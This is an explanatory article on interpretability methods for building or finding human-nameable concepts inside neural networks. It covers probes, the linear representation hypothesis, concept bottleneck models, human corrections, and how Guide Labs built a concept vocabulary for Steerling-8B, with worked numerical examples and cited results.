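# Symbolic, human-aligned knowledge representations inside neural networks

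## What it means for a network to hold knowledge as human concepts

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long chain of multiplications and additions. The multipliers, called weights, start out random, and training gradually adjusts them until the outputs are right. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, has billions of weights. Whatever it has learned about French geography or English grammar is stored somewhere in them, but nobody wrote that knowledge in and no file lists it. When the model gives a wrong answer, an engineer cannot find and delete the faulty entry, and usually has to train the model further on more examples instead.

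Some researchers want networks whose knowledge comes in units that people can recognise, name and correct. They can build these units in during training or look for them in existing networks. Both approaches belong to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks.

### Hidden states, directions and logits

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token's position, each layer outputs a list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. This list is the hidden state, and each number in it is an activation. Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this example uses two. Suppose that after "The capital of France is" the last hidden state is (2, 1). The model also stores two numbers for each word it could output: (3, 1) for "Paris" and (1, 2) for "Rome". To compute a word's score,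 or logit, the model multiplies the word's numbers by the matching entries of the hidden state and adds the results. "Paris" gets 2×3 + 1×1 = 7 and "Rome" gets 2×1 + 1×2 = 4. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities, about 95% for "Paris" and 5% for "Rome".

A direction is a fixed list of numbers, the same length as a hidden state, that can be added to the hidden state. Adding the direction (−1, 1) twice moves the hidden state from (2, 1) to (0, 3), the logits become 3 and 6, and the model outputs "Rome". In this toy model, the direction encodes something like "Italy rather than France", though neither entry means that on its own.

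Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for storing its knowledge any more legibly than this. A language model's training score depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose we rotate the toy model by a quarter turn, so that the hidden state becomes (−1, 2), the numbers for "Paris" (−1, 3) and those for "Rome" (−2, 1). Every activation has changed, yet the logits are still 7 and 4, so the training score is the same. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that the main channel between a language model's layers can be rotated in the same way. Within some layers, a function acts on each unit separately, which gives single units a special role, but even there one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A popular explanation is that networks encode more features than they have dimensions, so features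 must share units. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis, and units with mixed meanings also appear in networks that have enough dimensions to keep features separate. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) suggests that ordinary training may also break one concept into redundant pieces, each active in different contexts and entangled with pieces of other concepts.

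Language models may learn human concepts, since people wrote their training text using human categories, and some of those categories probably help predict it. But the training score doesn't require models to use them.

### The aim, and three requirements inside it

*Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (Zhang and Zhu, 2018), a survey of work on image recognition, gives an early account of the hoped-for benefits of legible networks. These were "human-computer communications at the semantic level", learning from very few labelled examples, and a way to debug a network's representations by their meaning. The survey's best example is a network that labels attributes of faces. When researchers masked the mouths in two photographs, or pasted other mouths over them, the score for "lipstick" hardly changed. The network was relying on other parts of the face, such as the eyes, that tended to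 accompany lipstick in the training photographs. Researchers cannot detect this fault from high accuracy on test images. Debugging by meaning would mean finding that "lipstick" depends on "eyes" and removing that dependence.

Knowledge that is both symbolic and aligned with human concepts must meet three requirements. First, its units must be discrete and combinable, so that a symbol keeps its meaning wherever it occurs and joins with other symbols by rule, as words do. Second, the units must match concepts that people have. Third, the model's output must depend on those units.

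A network can meet any one of these conditions without the other two, as three hypothetical versions of the lipstick network illustrate. In the first, a layer assigns each face a string of codes from a fixed list of 512. The codes are discrete and recombine in an orderly way from face to face, but none corresponds to anything a person could name, and no later layer uses them. In the second, an activation rises smoothly with the redness of the lips. Anyone would recognise what it tracks, but it is a graded quantity and the lipstick score does not depend on it. In the third, the score depends on a graded blend of eye contour, skin brightness and photographic grain, which is neither a symbol nor a human concept.

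A discrete symbol can be spread over many units of a network. In *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI*, Silver and Mitchell (2023) define a symbol as a mark, sign or object that refers to a concept, and they assume that brains and deep networks encode both symbols and concepts as patterns across many units. Brain scans show much the same pattern whether a person reads "house" or the Portuguese "casa". In their view, symbols are mainly tools for communication between agents, while thinking itself uses the underlying patterns. If they are right, a network can communicate at the semantic level without computing in symbols, as long as its patterns map reliably to the symbols people use.

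### A concept as a pair, and five conditions on it

Guide Labs, the developer of the language model Steerling-8B, gives the most explicit account of what would make a mapping between a model's variables and human concepts dependable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a variable in the model paired with a description for people. The variable, such as an activation or a direction, helps produce the output, and people can alter it to change the output. The description consists of a short label, a one-sentence explanation and a set of characteristic words. Other definitions are looser. Barez and colleagues, for example, count any distinct, reusable unit of information as a concept, whether or not a person could describe it. An advantage of the paired definition is that people can check how well the description fits the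 variable.

Suppose a network gives "Paris" a logit of 7, where 4 comes from the concept "France", 2 comes from "capital cities", and 1 is a residual that no concept accounts for. In general, the logit for an output *y* is the sum of the contributions φ_c(*y*) of all concepts *c*, plus a residual ρ(*y*). Madsen and colleagues set five conditions under which a person may rely on such a breakdown.

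Concept variables are native if the model computes its output through them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's hidden states as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. The units of one trained on a finished model are not native, because the model would run exactly the same without them.

Agreement means that a concept's stated contribution predicts what happens when someone intervenes on that concept. If "France" is said to contribute 4 to a logit, deleting it must lower the logit by 4, within a stated tolerance. Methods that measure the effect of a very small change can fail this test, because where the model's response has flattened out, a small change has no effect even though removing the concept might change the answer.

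An intervention is valid only if it puts the model in a state that its training covered. To learn how much the word "France" matters in a sentence, researchers often replace it with zeros or a random token. If the model was not trained on such inputs, it has to extrapolate, and its output reveals little about what the word contributed. Guide Labs addresses this by training on text with blanked-out tokens.

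Interpretation means that a variable's description accurately states what the variable encodes. In the paper's example of failure, a variable labelled "sports" also carries information about gender, a problem researchers call leakage. The variable's stated contribution can still correctly predict the effect of deleting it, even though the label is incomplete.

Coverage means that the concepts together account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the residual is reported. If 6.8 of the 7 points for "Paris" came from the residual, the breakdown would be exact but useless, because the concepts would account for only 0.2 points.

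A network's design can guarantee some of these properties. A concept bottleneck, a layer of named concepts through which a prediction must pass, guarantees nativeness. It also guarantees exact agreement if the prediction is simply the sum of the concepts' contributions. No design guarantees interpretation, which requires evidence of what people understand by the labels. Madsen and colleagues also limit their claim to particular questions about an output and do not promise that every part of the network is understandable.

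The five conditions do not include discreteness or rules of combination. Contributions are only added together, and the sum of "dogs", "cats" and "chase" does not show which animal is chasing unless something also marks each animal's role. A model could therefore satisfy all five conditions without being fully symbolic.

### Are concepts directions?

The toy model assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a hidden state is roughly a sum of directions, one per feature, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is present. One can therefore measure a feature by projecting the hidden state onto its direction, and strengthen the feature by adding more of that direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) traces much of the idea's appeal to word vectors from 2013,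 in which the step from "king" to "queen" roughly equalled the step from "man" to "woman". Such regularities proved fragile, as one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in early tests but under 30% in a larger collection.

The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis says that all the features a network uses are directions. Researchers have found clear exceptions, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong form "almost certainly false" for today's language models, but defends using directions for the many concepts they fit reasonably well. The weak form says only that some features are directions. Plenty of evidence supports it, including directions for the sentiment of film reviews and the latitude of cities, but it is nearly impossible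 to refute because a defender can always say that a failed case is not one of those features. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to specify one model, one location in it, one feature and one set of data. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise describes a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. One such question is whether the rotated toy model represents France in the same way as the original.

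Two findings in the survey are especially relevant to human concepts. The first comes from a small model that learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Simple classifiers that looked for "black" and "white" pieces in its hidden states reached only 62–75% accuracy, but accuracy rose to 99% when researchers looked for "mine" and "yours" instead. The model represented the board in terms that people can easily understand, though researchers did not try those terms first. The second finding is that two language models represent the relation between a country and its capital linearly, but not the relation between a company and its chief executive. This difference corresponds to how often the pairs occur together in the training text, so rarer knowledge may have no simple direction that people can label.

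### Decodable is not the same as used

The Othello classifiers are probes, small classifiers that researchers train to predict a property from a model's hidden states. A probe's success shows that the property is decodable, but not that the model uses it to produce its output.

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether BERT, a language model, uses a grammatical property that probes can read from it. They found the directions from which probes could read the property, deleted them from the last hidden state and measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

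| Property | Probe accuracy | Words correct after removing the property | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 94% | 94% |
| Type of named entity | 94% | 83% | 93% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92% | 62% | 90% |
| Part of speech, fine | 90% | 12% | 56% |
| Grammatical dependency | 76% | 7% | 12% |

Phrase starts are clearly decodable (always guessing the more common answer would score 59%), but deleting them does not hurt performance. Coarse part of speech is the clearest example of a property that the model uses. The collapse in the bottom row is less dramatic than it looks, because random deletion on the same scale does nearly as much damage. The top row does not prove that BERT never uses phrase boundaries. Elazar and colleagues suspect that an earlier layer uses them, and Barez and colleagues add that a model may hold a second copy of whatever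 an experimenter removes.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied the distinction to truthfulness. They took a probe that reads truth from a model with 9 billion weights and used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's hidden states into features. They ranked the features by how much the probe relied on them, then by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing 16 shared features flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones. Removing 54 shared features flipped 27%. On statements held back from the ranking, the gap between shared and probe-only features shrank to 12% against 8.5%, so the order of the groups is better established than the size of the difference.

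A network can also rely on information that is hard to decode, so probe accuracy can be a misleading guide to which layers to edit. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image network to count shapes and then transplanted hidden states between images. In the middle layers, a probe could barely decode the total from the image patches that contained shapes, yet transplanting the hidden state of one such patch from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2. In the final layers, the probe decoded the total with over 90% accuracy, but transplanting the patches' hidden states had no effect on the answer.

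The gap between holding information and using it matters for correcting errors. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) found that when a language model gave a wrong answer, a probe could recover the right one from the final layer 74% of the time. In those cases the model had the information but failed to use it, so supplying the fact again might not have helped.

### The promised benefit as an argument

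The hope that Zhang and Zhu expressed can now take the form of an argument with four premises.

1. The knowledge at issue sits in units that people can name, and each name covers what its unit carries.
2. The model's output depends on those units and on little else.
3. When the model errs, the error appears as a wrong unit, a wrong value or a wrong link that a person can recognise as wrong.
4. Changing that item changes the output to match, together with whatever follows from the change, and leaves everything else alone.

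If all four hold, a person can correct a model in terms of meaning, without gathering new examples and retraining it. Nativeness, agreement and coverage bear on what the output depends on, and interpretation bears on the names. The premise about the effects of a change is the least secure, because it does not follow from the others. Barez and colleagues warn that even an experimentally confirmed mechanism does not automatically give reliable control over behaviour. In the lipstick network, for example, cutting the link from "eyes" would stop the network from relying on eyes but would not create a link from "mouth". If training never formed that link, the repaired network would have little basis for its output.

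## Forcing a prediction through named concepts

A concept bottleneck forces a network to base its output only on named concepts. Researchers tried this on faces and animals in 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate than those systems. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the idea with modern networks and asked whether an expert could improve a model's output by correcting the concepts it predicted.

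### From pixels to concepts to a label

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first, *g*, takes an input *x*, such as a photograph, and outputs a score for each of *k* concepts. The second, *f*, takes those scores and outputs a label, so the whole model computes *f*(*g*(*x*)). Koh and colleagues' method can convert almost any network by resizing one of its layers to *k* units and training each unit to match one concept. The design also works outside image recognition. For example, Madsen and colleagues use such a layer in a language model.

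Each training example needs an input, its true label and the true value of every concept. Training reduces two losses, or measures of error. The concept loss compares the scores from *g* with the true concept values, and the task loss compares the label from *f* with the true label. The trained model predicts the concepts itself, so new inputs need no concept labels.

Suppose a classifier has to tell northern cardinals from scarlet tanagers, two red birds. It scores three concepts from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and its linear final layer multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. For a photograph of a cardinal with its crest flattened, the numbers might be as follows.

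| Concept | Score | Weight for cardinal | Weight for tanager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red body | 0.9 | 2 | 2 |
| Crest | 0.2 | 3 | −2 |
| Black wings | 0.4 | −2 | 3 |

The cardinal's logit is 0.9×2 + 0.2×3 − 0.4×2 = 1.6, and the tanager's is 0.9×2 − 0.2×2 + 0.4×3 = 2.6. The model outputs "scarlet tanager" with a probability of 73%. If a person notices the crest and raises its score from 0.2 to 1, the final layer recomputes the logits as 4.0 for the cardinal and 1.0 for the tanager. The model then outputs "northern cardinal" with a probability of 95%.

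The person only had to recognise a crest, which is easier than recognising a species. But the correction applies only to this photograph. The weights in *g* have not changed, so the model will probably miss the next flattened crest too.

### Training the two parts apart or together

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the model. In independent training, *g* learns from the concept labels while *f* learns from the true concept values. This prepares *f* well for corrections, because a corrected score is the kind of input it was trained on. But *f* was not trained on *g*'s mistakes, so it tends to do worse when nobody corrects them.

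Sequential training fits *g* first and then trains *f* on *g*'s predictions, so *f* can learn to put less weight on concepts that *g* predicts badly. But *f* uses true concept values less well, because it wasn't trained on them.

Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising the task loss plus λ times the concept loss, where the designer chooses λ. A common loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. For the uncorrected cardinal, this gives a task loss of 1.31 and a concept loss, summed over the three concepts, of 2.23. With λ = 1 the total is 3.54, most of it from the concepts. With λ = 0.01 the total is 1.34, and the concepts account for less than 2% of it. Training can then lower the total by shifting the "crest" unit towards whatever helps to separate the species, even if the unit then tracks crests less well.

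### The original tests on birds and knees

The bird experiment used 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Crowdworkers had labelled each photograph with 312 attributes, but inconsistently, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. For example, they recorded black wings for every crow if most crows in the data had them. They kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species shared.

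The knee experiment used 36,369 X-ray observations from 4,172 patients. The task was to predict the severity of osteoarthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists had graded, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The table gives the share of birds that each model misidentified and its root-mean-square error on the knee scale, which measures the typical distance from the true grade and gives large errors more weight.

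| Model | Birds misidentified | Error in knee grade |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |

On the knee task, the bottleneck did not increase the error, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. The task suited the bottleneck because radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade. On the bird task, the bottleneck raised the error by 2 to 7 percentage points.

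Koh and colleagues also pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, giving each species its own kind of scenery in training and a different kind in testing. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the test birds, and the bottleneck models misidentified 48–50%. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so the concept appeared against many backgrounds in training, and the bottleneck models were less likely to confuse it with any one of them.

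To test corrections, the researchers used a program that replaced predicted concept values with the recorded ones. On the knee task, correcting two concepts cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. On the bird task, the program corrected groups of related attributes, such as all the wing colours, in random order, and large gains required correcting several groups. The independent models benefited most, as expected from their training. Supplying the true concepts to a joint knee model trained with λ = 0.01 made its predictions slightly worse.

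These simulated corrections were optimistic, particularly for birds. The program never misread a photograph, and its "true" values were the majority values for each species, so a full set of corrections would come close to identifying the species.

### When a correction helps

Later work found that the benefit depends heavily on which concepts people correct. In the cardinal example, raising "red body" from 0.9 to 1 would add the same amount to both logits and leave the label wrong. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) reports that halving the error on birds took 43 corrections when concepts were corrected in random order, but 12 when the least certain were corrected first. Under that rule, the first correction for the cardinal would be "black wings", since its score of 0.4 is closest to 0.5. Setting it to 0 would also fix the label.

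Corrections cannot help much if the concepts carry little information about the label. For this reason, corrections had only minor effects on two image datasets in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). The form of the concept scores also affects how much corrections help. A designer can round every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the final layer. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), models of this kind performed far worse than the paper's own models at first and improved slowly until a large share of their concepts had been corrected.

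### Bottlenecks without a fully labelled training set

Koh and colleagues' method needs concept labels for the whole training set, which few datasets have. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) avoid this by adding the bottleneck to an already trained network. For each concept, they collect 50 images that show it and 50 that do not. These images can come from a different dataset. They fit a linear classifier to separate the hidden states of the two groups and use the direction perpendicular to its boundary as the concept's direction. Projecting a new image's hidden state onto that direction gives the concept score. The only other part they train is a linear final layer that maps scores to labels, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero.

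With only eight concepts, such a model was nearly as good as the original network at recognising malignant skin lesions. The chance that it scored a random malignant lesion above a random benign one was 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the original. But on CIFAR-100, a set of everyday images in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 70% to 52% even with 170 concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues then added a second predictor, called a residual, which predicts the label directly from the hidden state to make up for what the concepts miss. This brought accuracy back to 68%, but it also let the model use information outside the named concepts, which the bottleneck was meant to prevent.

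The linear final layer also allows lasting corrections, because setting the weight between a concept and a label to zero changes the model's behaviour on every input. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this with nine models trained on misleading images, such as keyboards that always appeared with a cat. Thirty volunteers looked at the most heavily weighted concepts for the affected class and removed those that seemed irrelevant, taking about 34 seconds per model. On new images without the misleading association, accuracy for that class rose from 62% to 72%. Removing concepts at random lowered accuracy to 60%, while retraining on images without the association raised it to 82%. The volunteers achieved about half the gain from retraining, without any new data.

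Somebody still has to choose the concepts and find example images. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) automate both steps in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*. They ask GPT-3, a language model, to list each class's important features, the things usually seen around it, and its broader categories. They then filter out long phrases, near-duplicates, phrases too close to the class names, and concepts that seem absent from the training images.

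Oikarinen and colleagues attach the remaining phrases to units using CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. They train each unit's activation to rise and fall with CLIP's scores for its phrase across the training images, and discard units that match poorly. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, their model used about 4,500 concepts and reached 72% accuracy, compared with 76% for the original network. It labeled one photograph of a strainer as a poke bonnet, a type of hat, and setting the activation of "a hat" to zero corrected the label.

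The names are only as reliable as CLIP's scores. For specialised fields such as medicine, where CLIP may perform poorly, Oikarinen and colleagues recommend using human concept labels if they exist.

### A vector instead of a number

A bottleneck loses accuracy when its concepts leave out something the label depends on. One remedy is to add unlabelled units to the bottleneck, but the final layer can then draw on those units instead of the named ones. In *Concept Embedding Models* (2022), Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues found that correcting concepts in a model with these added units had little effect.

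An alternative, the concept embedding model, uses a larger representation for each named concept. For every image and concept, it computes one vector, **c**⁺, for the case where the concept is present and another, **c**⁻, for the case where it is absent. It also estimates the probability *p* that the concept is present, and passes the mixture *p***c**⁺ + (1 − *p*)**c**⁻ to the final layer. If *p* is 0.2 for "crest", the final layer receives one-fifth of the "present" vector plus four-fifths of the "absent" one. When a person confirms the crest, *p* becomes 1 and the final layer receives **c**⁺ alone. Training replaces each *p* with the true value a quarter of the time so that the final layer learns to handle corrections.

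The vectors depend on the image, so the one for "crest" can carry details about this particular bird as well as the fact that it has a crest. In a test on celebrity photographs with labels for only six concepts, the model was about 5 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary network. Its accuracy improved when it was given correct concept values and dropped only a little after a few wrong ones.

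Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that this tolerance of wrong values arises because even the wrong vector carries useful information about the label. If so, the vector encodes more than the concept it is named for, which is a form of leakage. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that concept embedding models gained less from correct values on the bird photographs than standard bottlenecks did, and it treats a small gain as a sign that information is bypassing the concepts.

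### A comparison with a known answer

On real photographs, it is hard to tell whether a failure comes from the model or from poor concept labels. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses generated pictures of cartoon robots, which a known rule divides into two types by their body parts. An ordinary network classified 88% of them correctly. The table shows the accuracy of two kinds of bottleneck before and after a program supplied the true values of the concepts each model was uncertain about. For concepts written by a language model, the standard bottleneck is the label-free version.

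| Source of concepts | Model | No corrections | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true rule | Standard | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| The true rule | Embedding | 84.2% | 87.8% | 89.3% | 89.2% |
| An annotator's list | Standard | 77.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| An annotator's list | Embedding | 85.8% | 88.0% | 88.1% | 87.6% |
| A language model | Label-free | 72.7% | 66.6% | 64.3% | 64.1% |
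| A language model | Embedding | 85.3% | 85.2% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

With the right concepts, a single correction let the standard bottleneck outperform the ordinary network. However, the annotator's list covered only the six foot shapes that appeared in training, and 40% of the test robots had other shapes. Even with every listed concept corrected, the standard bottleneck classified only 77% of those robots correctly, against 92% of the rest, because the list had no concepts for the unfamiliar feet. The embeddings contained information about these feet, and a probe trained on such robots could recover it with 99% accuracy. But the final layer had learned from familiar feet and made little use of this information.

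When the concepts came from the language model, replacing the label-free bottleneck's concept predictions with true values made it less accurate. Skirzyński and colleagues traced this to leakage by feeding models their own concept answers, rounded to yes or no. Rounding changed no answer, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the final layer must have depended on the exact scores. The embedding model's steady results in the same test are weak evidence of robustness, since it was rarely uncertain and the program made corrections on only about 5% of robots.

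Which questions the corrector gets wrong also matters. A simulated expert and a language model each answered about 80% of the robot questions correctly. Across the true rule's concepts and the annotator's list, the standard bottleneck achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections with the expert's answers, but 11% with the language model's. The language model did no better than chance on whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

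Bottlenecks can also be useful without corrections. In a second task, models checked completed Sudoku grids and passed doubtful ones to a person, with a target of 99% accuracy on the rest. The ordinary network could handle only 3% of the grids itself, while a standard bottleneck with a concept for each row, column and block could handle 80%. This task is ideal for a bottleneck because a grid is valid exactly when all 27 concepts are true.

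### When people make the corrections

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested these models with 705 people. In one study, participants sorted photographs of two sparrow species, either alone or with help from a model that was 80% accurate. Average accuracy was 73% for people working alone, 79% for those who saw the model's label and 82% for those who also saw its six concepts. Letting people change the concepts as well raised it only to 83%.

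About a third of the participants who could change concepts never did so. The others reached 86%, significantly above the group that saw only the label, though they may have been more motivated. In a second study, on spotting fraudulent emails, excluding people who made no changes did not alter the result. Bogani and colleagues take this as evidence that motivation is not the whole explanation. The email concepts, such as "time pressure", were more open to interpretation than a striped chest, and participants were no more accurate on emails where they had changed a concept.

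People may also change concepts for reasons other than fixing errors. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), only about half of the experts' changes corrected errors. Bogani and colleagues' participants did target mistakes, changing 33% of the wrong sparrow concepts and only 5% of the right ones, but the simulated experts in the bird and knee tests fixed every error they came to.

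## Building the vocabulary of human concepts

To train a model to predict through named concepts, a designer needs a list of concepts and many examples labelled with them. Human labellers, word lists and language models can help supply these, but each source has faults that training passes on to the model.

### Attributes labelled by hand

In the original bottleneck tests, a single crowdworker with no bird expertise labelled each bird photograph. Koh and colleagues note that some workers might call a belly red where others would call it rufous, a reddish brown. Taking the majority vote within each species settled such disagreements, but it also assigned leg and tail attributes to photographs that didn't show those parts.

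*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared the species-wide labels, which were set by vote, with the workers' original ones. The two matched for about 82% of photograph-attribute pairs, and for only 84% of the pairs where the worker was most certain. Hidden body parts explain some of the mismatches. In other cases, the vote erased real differences between males and females, or a worker had labelled a bird's tail when only its head was in the picture.

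With species-wide labels, a model that recognises the species can reach 100% concept accuracy without checking each attribute, because the species determines them all. To measure how well the attributes alone identify a species, Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the workers' original labels, without photographs. The best classifier identified the species of 37.5% of the birds, while widely used bottleneck models exceed 70%. The labels are noisy, and photographs show shades that yes-or-no labels leave out, so 37.5% is not a strict ceiling. But the models also seem to use cues that the vocabulary doesn't name. When Saralajew and colleagues made each concept score depend on one small patch of the photograph, a probe's accuracy at predicting species from the scores fell from 72% to 43%.

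### Word lists

A vocabulary of concepts for a language model must cover law, medicine, cooking and everything else people write about, which is too much to label by hand. In *PaCE*, Luo and colleagues (2024) started with the 40,000 most frequent words in the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of English texts. They had GPT-4 write around 30 short passages to illustrate each word, then computed a direction for the word from another model's hidden states on those passages.

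This takes little work and covers many concepts, but the list is limited by the texts it comes from. According to *LScDC* (2019), which describes a dictionary of scientific English, the Brown Corpus contains 500 samples of American writing published in 1961, about a million words. It therefore lacks newer words such as "website" and "GPS". Single words also express many ideas poorly. Madsen and colleagues, for example, want concepts as specific as "ranked-choice ballot counting", which no single word expresses.

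### Lists proposed by a language model

A language model can propose phrases instead, as GPT-3 did for the label-free bottleneck. Invalid concepts can survive the filtering, including some that no photograph could show. More errors arise when a vision-language model (one that relates images to text) replaces humans in labelling which images contain each concept. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, tested three such methods on three datasets, using the experts' concept lists so that only the labelling differed. The machine-made labels could still differ considerably from the experts', and many models gave the right answer even though their concepts were poor.

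High accuracy is weak evidence that a concept vocabulary is good. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) reached over 85% accuracy on a set of everyday images with concepts named by random strings of letters, and again with terms from Roman law. This happens because many recent bottlenecks multiply the hidden state *h* by a matrix *A* to get concept scores, then multiply the scores by a matrix *B* to get the output. Since *B*(*Ah*) = (*BA*)*h*, the two steps amount to one linear classifier applied directly to the hidden state. With enough concepts, training can find a *B* that recovers almost any such classifier, whatever the concepts are called. When Tapli and colleagues put a non-linear function between the hidden state and the concept scores, the choice of concepts did affect accuracy.

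The labelling procedure can also reveal an image's class through its concept labels. Some pipelines, such as the one in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), search each training image only for concepts proposed for its own class. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaced every concept name in one such pipeline with a meaningless phrase like "bird pizza". The model could still identify birds correctly from one or two concepts, because each phrase could be marked present only in images of the classes it was assigned to.

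*Concepts Worth Having* (2026) reports that adding expert labels for a small part of a dataset made concept predictions substantially more accurate than using machine-made labels alone.

### Atlas, from documents to tags

Guide Labs derived the concept vocabulary for training Steerling-8B from the kind of text the model would process. *Atlas* (Monson, Azim and Adebayo, 2025) first described the pipeline, and Madsen and colleagues give a fuller account.

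The team sampled 6.6 million documents, balanced across categories such as web pages, academic writing, mathematics and code. A long document can cover several unrelated subjects, so they split each document into chunks of consecutive sentences totalling about 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code. This gave 44 million chunks.

Mistral Small 3.1, a language model with 24 billion weights, then wrote 10 to 15 short tags for each chunk, following instructions that varied with the type of text. Tags for web pages had to cover the topic, purpose, tone and minor details, and tags for mathematics also had to cover things like the proof technique. For a passage on the odds of meeting a rare Pokémon, the tags included "video-games", "how-to", "neutral" and "random-generation". The team chose this model largely for its reliability, since a 1% rate of badly formatted answers would have spoiled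 nearly half a million chunks.

The result was about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct. Many were near-synonyms. The team accepted this because later steps could merge duplicates but not recover untagged ideas.

### From tags to 33,732 concepts

To group the tags, the team converted each distinct tag into a list of 768 numbers, with similar numbers for tags with similar meanings. They then sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters using k-means, a standard algorithm that repeatedly assigns each tag to the nearest cluster centre and moves each centre to the average of its tags. For example, "missing pet" and "missing dog" belong in the same cluster.

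The tags in some clusters had no common meaning, so the team used Mistral to rate how well each cluster's tags fitted together, based on samples from the cluster's centre, its edge and the cluster as a whole. The team discarded 17,443 clusters that fell below set scores and kept 62,557. They then used Mistral to generate a label of one to six words and a one-sentence description for each remaining cluster from 50 to 100 of its tags. The team linked concepts with very similar labels and descriptions, used a language model to write one new label for each linked group, and repeated the process until few mergers remained.

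The final vocabulary has 33,732 labels. About 33,600 came from the clusters, and the rest came from fixed lists that the team wrote for tone, references to demographic groups, and topics relevant to AI alignment.

Merging makes the vocabulary manageable but loses detail. In one of Monson and colleagues' examples, a passage about a god and a farmer competing to marry the goddess Inanna had the tag "goddess-suitors". After merging, the tag became the concept "Divine Feminine Figures", which fits Inanna but not her suitors.

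### Labels that record only presence

The team still had to label the whole training corpus of about 1.5 trillion tokens, so they trained a smaller model, the annotator. It converts each chunk into a list of numbers and compares this with a similar list for each concept. They trained it on 2.3 million of the original chunks, chosen to include more of the rare concepts, and labeled each chunk with the concepts that its tags had been merged into.

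These labels record only which concepts are present in a chunk. If a chunk about Jupiter's moon Io lacks the label "Planetary moons", the concept may be absent, or Mistral may not have written a matching tag. An annotator trained to treat every missing label as an absence learns to reject concepts that are present. But if training ignores missing labels, the annotator can get a perfect score by marking all 33,732 concepts as present in every chunk.

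The team combined two losses to avoid both outcomes. One rewards the annotator for finding the recorded concepts, and the other discourages overconfident predictions of unrecorded ones while allowing that some of them are probably present.

Missing labels distort scoring too. Suppose the annotator predicts ten concepts for a chunk and nine are present, but the record lists only six of those nine. The annotator's measured precision, the share of its predictions counted as correct, is then 60%, while its true precision is 90%.

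Guide Labs therefore relied mainly on Mistral to judge the annotator's predictions on a scale from 1 (absent) to 5 (central to the text). On chunks held back from training, the average was 2.94, compared with 3.50 for the concepts inherited from tags. The team counted any score of 2 or more as a success, although the judge's instructions define 2 as a weak or tangential connection. By that standard, 98% of the inherited concepts succeeded. Mistral had also written the tags and the labels, so it may share their blind spots, though human raters scored small matched samples about 0.4 points higher. Since the judge saw only the concepts the annotator had predicted, its scores don't measure how many the annotator missed. Those omissions matter because Steerling-8B's training treats every unlisted concept as absent.

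### What it means that science takes 38%

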